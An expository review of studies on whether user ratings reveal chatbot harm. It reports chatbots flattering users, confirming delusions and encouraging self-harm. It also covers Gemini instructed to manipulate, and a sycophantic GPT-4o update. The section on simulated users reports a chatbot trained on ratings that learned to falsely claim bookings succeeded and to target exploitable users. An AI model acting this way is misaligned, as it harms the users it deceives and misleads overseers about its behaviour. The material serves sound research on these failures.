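For the most vulnerable users, the score for identical advice fell by two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe", when the judge was given the user's profile. For users with plenty of resources, the judge without a profile was, if anything, slightly too strict.

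The size of the drop is less certain than it looks, because the instructions partly created it. They allowed the judge to take off a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability. This rule could account for up to half of the two-point drop and all of the small rise for low-vulnerability users. The fall in health scores for medium-vulnerability users is better evidence, because no such rule applied to them.

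No human expert checked the scores, and nobody followed the advice. The study therefore shows that information about a user can change a judge's assessment, but not that the lower score is right. Still, the direction of the change is believable and fits what Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found when they had real health conversations rescored with the user's history.

The researchers tested whether users could close the gap by telling the chatbot more, adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question. With more facts, the average safety score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about the users.

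Users' choice of which facts to mention didn't cause the remaining gap. Kempermann and colleagues asked regular chatbot users which facts they would be most likely to include, and asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. For health questions, the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts. People may reveal less in practice than they say they would in a survey, especially about debt or illness.

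AttuneBench also tested whether background information helps by giving the models each participant's starting mood and psychological profile for 25 conversations. Most models' overall scores didn't improve. The two results are compatible, because knowing that someone is deep in debt matters when judging investment advice, but a personality score may not show whether they wanted comfort or a plan in a particular conversation.

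### Professionals who played the client

Mental health workers know things about risk that most users don't. For *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty (2025) asked eight of them to try Wysa, a chatbot that offers exercises based on therapy, and Replika, a companion app, in the summer of 2023. The group included trainee psychotherapists, assistant psychologists, crisis-line volunteers, a social worker and a social care worker, and averaged just under two years' experience.

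Each person played the kind of client they met at work, usually for 10 to 15 minutes with each chatbot, and then discussed the conversations in an interview. They named many failures:

- Wysa offered a grounding exercise, a technique for calming down, to a social worker who had said she was being abused. It also failed to understand that another "client" was homeless.
- When a volunteer played someone disclosing sexual abuse in childhood, Wysa blurred out the age they had typed. The professionals worried that evasive responses like this could make a person feel ashamed.
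- Replika suggested sending selfies to the social worker playing an abused woman, and assured her that nobody would ever find out about their messages.
- Both chatbots were slow to recognise hints of suicide. Replika told one volunteer who said they were suicidal, "you are important XOXO".

The comment about secret messages might sound comforting to other readers of the transcript, but the social worker knew that abusers often search their partners' phones. The professionals also recognized when a chatbot had done something right. One approved of Wysa's refusal to give a diagnosis, which a user who wanted one might have marked as unhelpful.

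The role-play is good evidence that the chatbots could produce these replies and that people trained in this work considered the replies dangerous. It can't show how often real clients received such replies, because the professionals deliberately raised serious problems and tried each chatbot only briefly. Both apps may also have changed in the more than three years since the role-play.

The study also can't show how a real client would have felt. A social worker pretending to be abused isn't frightened, hasn't spent months talking to Replika and can close the app without losing anything. She found Wysa's animated pictures frustrating and assumed that people facing domestic violence would too. She may well be right, but a crisis-line volunteer in the same study found Wysa cute and comforting. Some people in real distress might agree with the volunteer, while others might be more hurt than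 either of them imagined.

Moylan and Doherty acknowledge that acting a part doesn't fully reproduce a real conversation, and that worries about AI replacing professionals may have affected the judgements. A fairer comparison would have clients and professionals rate the same replies, with both groups knowing the clients' circumstances.

### What to ask the user and what to ask an outsider

Users are the best source on how a reply felt and what they needed from it. Only the person moving house knew that the chatbot's cheerfulness annoyed them, and only Robert's users knew whether its praise came across as a joke or as bullying. An outsider who disagrees with them about this is guessing. It's best to ask users soon after the conversation, since the participant in AttuneBench gave different answers a few weeks later.

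Users can also say what they had already told the chatbot to stop doing, and whether they could act on its advice. The person with fibromyalgia, for example, knew that a recommendation to stay active was no use to them. But a user's report of being hurt doesn't prove that a reply was inaccurate or badly judged. Someone may resent being told to keep a doctor's appointment even if the advice is sound.

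Outside readers with relevant expertise judge a reply's accuracy and risk better than users do. A user's satisfaction is poor evidence of either, partly because people can miss harm while it is happening. A doctor knows whether it is dangerous to stop a drug suddenly, and a crisis worker knows which remarks call for urgent questions. General crowdworkers lack this knowledge, so adding more of them won't supply a missing medical fact.

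Neither the user nor the doctor can tell alone whether advice was safe for a particular person. A company that wants to assess Reply C should therefore first ask the user about the drug and the illness, then give the answers to the doctor with the transcript. It shouldn't average the two verdicts, because a score halfway between the user's "kind" and the doctor's "dangerous" wouldn't represent either person's judgment.

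## Do people notice harm while it is happening?

The user who received Reply C liked it, gave it a thumbs-up and cancelled the appointment. If most people react this way to harmful replies, a company can't detect the harm from their ratings, however carefully it collects them. Researchers can check whether most people do react this way only with evidence of harm other than the rating, such as a false belief or a message the user later wishes they hadn't sent.

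### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such evidence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team studied what they call disempowerment, which happens when a chatbot leads someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly tell them that the land is only scrub, press them into caring less about it, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their view.

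A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, because it doesn't reveal the facts of the person's situation or what they value. The researchers therefore mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could have these effects. The table shows the three kinds, with rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Severe | Moderate |
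|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 |

Each kind of severe potential appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But at the rate found for severe reality distortion, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with that potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

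A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. On a human-labelled test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating.

That is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that people hadn't rated severe. The first filter also removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues say their figures aren't precise estimates, and the rates for severe cases are best read as orders of magnitude.

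The researchers also had Opus summarise groups of similar conversations. Claude distorted reality mainly by agreeing with what the user already believed, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", or by claiming certainty about things it couldn't know. It seldom invented facts. The most common subject of these distortions was what another person thought or felt. In conversations about values, users asked "am I wrong?" and Claude called a partner toxic or manipulative. In conversations about actions, it wrote romantic messages in full and advised users when to send them.

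Opus then looked for signs that the potential had become real. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720), signs of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270), and no signs of distorted value judgements. Some people in the first group had ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. People in the second group had typically sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

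These counts leave out people who never realised the mistake, and people who realised it later but didn't return to the same conversation to say so.

### What the users' thumbs showed

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers used a separate set to study ratings. It contained more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The same Claude models classified these interactions, and the researchers then compared positivity rates, meaning the share of ratings that were thumbs-up.

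For each of the three kinds of potential, conversations rated moderate or severe had a higher positivity rate than the baseline for the whole set. The rate was also above the baseline when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but well below it when they showed signs of distorted actions or value judgements.

Anthropic's summary describes a reversal in which users rate conversations poorly once they appear to have acted on them, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The researchers identified distorted actions largely by the user's regret, so the result may mostly show that people who complain in a conversation also press thumbs-down. They probably did not count users who acted on poor advice and remained happy with it. The result for value judgements may rest on very few cases, since the December sample contained none.

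The finding about false beliefs doesn't have this problem, because its signs include accepting a belief as well as acting on it. It is the study's best evidence that people can miss harm while it is happening, but it still depends on whether Opus correctly identified the beliefs as false from the transcript alone.

Sharma and colleagues name several limits of their study. They treated each thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a rating of the whole conversation, so a user might have been rating a harmless reply in a conversation that also contained a harmful one. Users rated only the replies they received, and they might have liked a more balanced answer just as much or more. Users also choose whether to give a rating, and Anthropic notes that those who do tend to rate replies that stand out as very good or very bad.

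The researchers found the same pattern within every topic, so a difference in topics doesn't explain the result. Personal conversations would not, for example, look popular just because programmers pressed thumbs-down whenever code failed. Within a topic, though, people who want reassurance may rate more generously than people who want a fact. The researchers conclude only that if users found this kind of reply obviously unpleasant, the ratings ought to reflect it.

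Late regrets are especially hard to see because of when people rate replies. Suppose 1,000 people receive advice like Reply C. That evening, 60 press thumbs-up and 20 press thumbs-down, giving a positivity rate of 75%. A month later, 300 people know they are worse off, but only 10 of them, none of whom had rated the reply before, go back and press thumbs-down. The positivity rate falls to 67%. A company would be unlikely to guess from this drop that the advice had hurt three in ten of the people who received it.

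The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or the mix of feedback may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer of them to complain about, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings even if they were no more common.

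### Would a preference model choose these replies?

Companies often train chatbots with a preference model rather than directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would favour disempowering replies.

Opus wrote 3,600 imaginary conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking what to do. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering. If a user asked for a moral verdict, a reply counted as disempowering if it simply gave the verdict, but not if it helped the user consult their own values.

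The researchers had a preference model pick its favourite from a growing number of replies. With more replies, the choice depends more on the model's preferences and less on luck. For comparison, they used one artificial selector that picked a disempowering reply whenever one was available and another that always avoided them.

Anthropic had trained its ordinary preference model to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. When the model had more replies to choose from, the share of its picks that were disempowering barely changed. It didn't show the strong preference for such replies that one might have expected from the thumbs ratings, but it didn't avoid them either, even though better replies were often available.

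Opus was an inconsistent judge. It sometimes gave opposite verdicts on replies that the researchers could hardly tell apart. At other times it judged replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best", which it treated as respect for the user's autonomy. By that standard, "you know your body best" might have counted in Reply C's favour. The imaginary conversations were also much more provocative than ordinary use, so the test is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

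### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments can show whether a flattering reply causes a user's good opinion, because they give comparable people different replies. In ratings from real conversations, a difference in opinion could instead come from differences between the people who received flattering replies and those who didn't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

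The researchers first found that eleven chatbots endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was acceptable. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

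In the experiments, participants got advice about a conflict with another person from either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was less ready to agree. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict, even after a single exchange. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Choosing between the two chatbots by their ratings would therefore have favored the one that made people less willing to repair the conflict.

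*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, suggests why participants didn't object. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Readers can easily notice an insult or a wrong date, but nothing prompts them to notice that a reply left out someone's point of view.

These participants may not have been harmed. Some may have been in the right, in which case apologizing would not have helped them. The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, which may differ from what they did. Any harm would also fall partly on the other person in the conflict, who does not rate the reply.

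### Chatbots with instructions to manipulate

People might notice manipulation more easily than flattery, since flattery is pleasant and manipulation often works through fear or guilt. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026).

Participants considered a public policy, two fictitious investment funds or two fictitious food supplements. About a third read information cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They gave the other version the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive people or invent information.

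Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Each cell of the table lists the score for the version instructed to manipulate, followed by the score for the other version.

| Statement | Health | Finance | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot was helpful | 3.16 / 2.71 | 4.06 / 3.90 | 4.24 / 4.25 |
| It gave a balanced and objective perspective | 2.64 / 2.48 | 3.47 / 3.56 | 3.50 / 3.70 |
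| Its main priority was helping me decide well | 2.99 / 2.73 | 3.82 / 3.80 | 3.50 / 3.64 |

Participants did not find the manipulative version less helpful. In the policy experiments the two versions scored almost the same, and for health the manipulative version scored nearly half a point higher. The paper doesn't report a test of these differences, but the groups averaged about 1,100 people, so the gap for health is unlikely to be due to chance.

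People may have found the manipulative health chatbot more helpful more because it was less boring than because they liked being manipulated. Participants found both health chatbots repetitive, especially the less manipulative one. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in safety rules on health made its responses duller. Still, the chatbot people found more helpful also reversed more people's preferences.

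The policy scores weakly suggest that participants noticed something. They rated the manipulative version 0.2 points lower for balance and slightly lower for putting their interests first. They may have sensed that it was pushing them and still found it helpful, perhaps because its responses were well informed.

A language model counted the manipulative tactics in the policy experiments only. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the manipulative version and 8.8% of replies from the other version. The model did well on clear examples, but on difficult ones it matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed a few of these difficult cases agreed weakly with the model (an alpha of 0.15) and not at all with ordinary people (−0.05). Even people looking for manipulation therefore had trouble recognising it in borderline cases, though the experts' weak agreement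 with the model makes it hard to say who was right.

Both versions of the chatbot tried to persuade people, so the study has no ratings of an honest one and can't show whether people would have preferred neutral advice. The manipulation also had little extra effect on many outcomes, and in the policy experiments the two versions changed people's minds at about the same rate, so the harm that participants seemed to overlook may not have occurred.

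### Missing the agreement in a kind reply

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether people can spot a reply that takes the writer's side. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

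The researchers distinguish three things a supportive reply can do. It can soothe the writer, for example by calling their feelings understandable. It can reframe the situation by offering another way to see it. Or it can endorse the writer's own account of who did what and who was wrong. Two language models, one from Alibaba and one from Anthropic, labelled 8,930 replies for these behaviours. The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the standard version. The friend version also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version did the opposite.

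Ninety-four adults in the United States then each read one post and its three replies, without being told who or what had written the replies. The researchers asked them to mark each behaviour, so the readers were looking for endorsement. Two raters with clinical training marked 60 of the same replies.

The adults found 60% of the instances of endorsement that both clinical raters had marked, and 86% of the instances of soothing. They rarely saw endorsement where both clinical raters had seen none. They rated the three versions about equally helpful, at 2.73 out of 4 for the standard version, 2.87 for the friend version and 2.78 for the therapist version.

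The 60% is based on only 18 of 30 instances, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The clinical raters often disagreed with each other about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40). Ordinary readers missed 12 of the 30 instances even though these were probably among the more obvious cases, since the clinical raters had agreed on them.

The helpfulness scores are weaker evidence because they compare the three versions as a whole, and the friend version endorsed the writer only somewhat more often than the therapist version did. Chi and colleagues don't report whether individual replies that endorsed the writer scored higher or lower than those that didn't, so large differences between replies could be lost in the averages.

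Despite the title, nobody in the study was a user. The raters read strangers' posts and had no stake in whether the writer was right. Someone who has just quarrelled with a sister may be even slower to notice that a reply has accepted their account without question. They may also know that their account is accurate, in which case a good friend would endorse it. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be appropriate, and they didn't measure whether it harmed anyone.

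### Delusions that kept people talking

The studies so far cover short exchanges or single conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens over months. It uses the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families did. Many of these people came through The Human Line Project, the support group whose reports Morrin and colleagues analysed. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

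One person came to believe that the chatbot was conscious and that its maker was committing genocide, and died by suicide. Another discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories about topics such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of AI sentience.

The researchers developed 28 labels and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. The model flagged signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. It also flagged some form of sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages, though the paper gives the share as both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%". One of the six sycophancy labels covers summarising what the user has said to show understanding, which ordinary chatbots and good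 listeners also do. A more worrying one covers telling users that they or their ideas had great significance, and it applied to 37.5% of the chatbots' messages.

The logs contain no thumbs ratings, but they show that the users kept talking. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. A company that inferred satisfaction from continued use would have been badly mistaken. If a reply counted as good whenever the user sent another message, about 98% of the chatbots' replies in these logs would count as good, assuming that the chatbots sent half of the messages and the last message in each conversation.

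Users may have had long conversations without being happy. A frightened person may keep asking for reassurance, and someone who believes the chatbot is alive may feel unable to leave it. It is also unclear whether romance led to longer conversations, because people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to bring it up. But the users or their families later described the experience as harmful, and much of what the chatbots did to encourage it would have looked like success at the time.

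The model's labels may be unreliable. They matched the researchers' labels moderately well overall (a kappa of 0.57), but hardly at all on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities (0.08). The researchers checked by hand every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and rejected 12 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 51 of the 133 flagged as violent. To look for messages that the model had missed, they checked only ten random messages for each label, too few to reveal much about something so rare.

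In response to the 69 confirmed messages about suicide or self-harm, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help a little over half the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm about a tenth of the time. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence, with 17% of cases in one part of the text and a third in the chart and introduction.

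Moore and colleagues had no comparison group and left out logs without signs of delusion, so they can't say how many people have similar conversations and come to no harm. Some users remained torn even after they began to doubt the chatbot. One suggested that the chatbot might have lied unknowingly, and decided to stay because a true friend wouldn't leave "after one fight".

### Following advice and feeling better

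*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who feel better after taking a chatbot's advice are right to credit the advice. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,302 people, chosen to represent the British population, to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

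Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions from the chatbot. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Even among those who had described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the chatbot's advice.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user helped a little, but even then the advice group did no better than the hobby group.

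Participants themselves judged the advice more favorably. When asked whether it had made them feel better, those who had followed it scored about a point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. But the gap was just as large in the hobby group, so these ratings don't show that advice about people's problems helped them more than a chat about a hobby would have. People who follow suggestions may be more motivated to begin with, or may feel they ought to report a benefit.

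The same trial shows how people could wrongly blame a chatbot. By the follow-up, about 6% to 8% of participants in every group had either become markedly worse or crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety. Some of those who got worse after seeking advice might have blamed the chatbot, but people who had only discussed hobbies got worse at a similar rate. Without this control group, researchers could have wrongly blamed the chatbot for all of the cases among people who sought advice.

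The trial provides little evidence about dangerous advice because a program checked every reply and had the chatbot rewrite those it flagged. The researchers later judged that, without this check, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. No participant reported seeing harmful or distressing content. Luettgau and colleagues also relied on participants' own reports that they had followed the advice. They studied single short conversations with people from the general population, so their results can't be extended to people like those in the delusion logs.

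### Could a contented user simply be unharmed?

In most of these studies, researchers found fault with replies that users said they liked. A sceptic could reasonably side with the users, who know their own lives and in many cases had asked for exactly what they got. Anthropic stresses that Claude did not push people into giving up their judgement, since they asked for verdicts and scripts and accepted them willingly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to someone else isn't always bad, and that high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

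This objection is strong for values and actions. Someone who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to send one that Claude drafted and never regret it. To call that person harmed, a researcher would have to show that the message went against their values, which is usually impossible from the transcript. Most conversations with action distortion potential may have done no harm, in which case their high ratings would be accurate.

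People who hold a false belief think it is true, so their satisfaction is no evidence of whether they have been misled. The user who cancels an appointment because of Reply C feels equally reassured whether or not the illness is returning. The harder problem is knowing that the user is wrong. Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs about what others thought or felt, and Opus couldn't check whether, for example, a partner really was manipulative, so some of the people it classed as misled may have been right.

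A user's contentment also doesn't show whether anyone else was harmed. If a sycophantic chatbot persuades a user not to apologise to a friend, the user may be happy even as the friendship ends. The friend might call that harm, and the user might agree once they miss the friend.

None of these studies collected ratings of the same reply from the same people both at the time and after its consequences were known. Later regret would be the clearest evidence that an earlier good rating was mistaken. The thumbs data compare different conversations, mostly from different people. They are consistent with users approving first and regretting later, but also with some people always being pleased and others always complaining.

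Later judgements aren't always better either. The man who was furious when ChatGPT refused to discuss something had learned more by the time he decided it had been right. But the participant in AttuneBench who changed many of their answers after a few weeks may just have been inconsistent. People also tend to judge advice by how things turned out. Someone who sends an honest message and gets a cruel answer may blame the chatbot that helped write it, while a user whose illness happens not to return may keep believing that Reply C was good advice.

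## What happens when chatbots are trained on user ratings?

If a company trains its chatbot on user ratings, the thumbs-up for Reply C helps determine what the chatbot tells later users who ask about cancelling a doctor's appointment.

### From a click to a training signal

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained versions of its chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. A company could use thumbs in much the same way. The researchers took four steps:

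1. They collected a million replies and labelled each one 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 if not. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in this set.
2. They trained a reward model, a program that scores replies, to predict how likely a user was to give a reply a heart.
3. The chatbot wrote four replies to a message. The reward model picked the one with the highest score, and the researchers trained the chatbot to write more replies like it.
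4. They repeated this thousands of times, alongside similar training with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

In the first step, a reply gets a 1 if the user gave it a heart, even if the reply is harmful. Every other reply gets a 0, whether the user found it dangerous, found it dull or never uses emojis.

Meta then tested three versions on real users, with at least a million messages for each. The versions differed only in how much weight the hearts had in training.

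| | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. Han and colleagues report lower scores for both helpfulness and safety, although they describe the gain as "maintaining" them.

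The goodbyes increased because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. In one example, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Asking fewer questions could do more harm than the extra goodbyes, because a chatbot often needs to know about a person's situation before it can give safe advice.

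The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users seldom give a refusal a heart. Filtering the training data for safety barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on the separate safety model to correct it.

### How training can reinforce a harm that nobody marked down

Training a chatbot on user ratings makes harmful replies rarer if users mark them down. If users rate harmful and harmless replies equally, the ratings do nothing to remove the harm. If harmful replies also offer something users enjoy, such as reassurance, training makes those replies more common.

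In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this effect mathematically. In an idealised version of training, the chance that the chatbot gives a particular reply changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the training. Suppose the chatbot answers the medication question with Reply C 30% of the time and Reply A 70% of the time before training. People who compare the two prefer Reply C 60% of the time. From this, a standard preference model gives Reply C a reward about 0.41 higher than Reply A's (the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40). Each increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives Reply C by 1.5.

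| Strength of training (β) | Chance of Reply C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

Raters were fairly evenly divided, but after strong training the chatbot nearly always gives Reply C. Real training is less extreme because companies combine several rewards and limit how far the chatbot can change. The formula multiplies a reply's existing probability, so it also implies that a chatbot that never gives replies like C won't start.

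Shapira and colleagues then measured how often replies that agree with users get higher rewards. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and had a chatbot write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of candidates increased agreement with the false belief on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

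Training on preferences therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy. Anthropic's preference model, for example, neither strongly favoured nor avoided disempowering replies in the test described earlier. But Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias towards sycophancy is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as happens with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They haven't tested this.

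They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the chatbot as little as possible, but they haven't trained a chatbot with it. The penalty would also require a program that can recognise false beliefs. Such a program could easily check a date, but not whether the medication user's illness had really gone.

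### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and how recent the data was. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI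 had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't blame the thumbs data alone in either account. It also published no comparison of the update with and without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the signal made.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

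The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on user ratings, the same kind of evidence used in training. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If people reward flattery in the ratings used for training, they will probably reward it in a trial too.

OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

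OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when user trials looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer users a choice of personalities. These measures address the failures OpenAI described, but the two accounts are statements of intent and can't show how well the measures worked.

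### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers had already warned that training on user feedback could go wrong in this way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. The users were themselves language models, with instructions on how to respond. The main chatbot was a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. Its behaviour got worse in four settings:

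- Therapy: users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Booking: the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- Advice: users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
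- Politics: the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful replies. The chatbot received a short description of each user's character. Even when only 2% of users could be exploited, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest suitable advice. The result held even when the descriptions didn't call the exploitable users gullible.

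Harm of this kind would be hard to find by checking conversations at random. A sample of 50 conversations would include no exploitable users about 36% of the time, and one or two in most other cases.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training. The safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests. A company that relied on those tests could have wrongly concluded that the chatbot was safe.

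Second, the researchers had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harm, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York given the weather.

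The experiments show what a chatbot can learn from ratings that reward harm, but not how often real people give such ratings. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users give these ratings, and they call the advice setting unrealistic.

Later work with real users found milder problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes some that arose with Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when goodbyes and flattery were common. They also often left a useful clarifying question unrated and rated the final answer instead, so a model trained to predict their ratings favoured long answers over questions.

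The researchers concluded that models predicting users' reactions were unsuitable for training the chatbot directly, and used these models only to help rank candidate replies when choosing examples for an earlier stage of training. Neither Meta study reports whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently, so the most worrying result from 2024 remains untested on real users.

### Training on what users write next

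Follow-up messages can show what was wrong with a reply as well as whether the user liked it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a model to rewrite replies that users complain about, addressing each complaint. They then train the chatbot to prefer the rewrite to the original. They discard rewrites that a reward model scores lower than the original, and they found that filtering for quality was essential. With simulated users who pointed out mistakes in mathematics, the method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

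Praise is riskier to train on. *WildReward* (2026) sorts follow-up messages into five categories, from "Explicit Rejection" to "Explicit Satisfaction". The medication user's happy answer to Reply C would presumably count as satisfaction.

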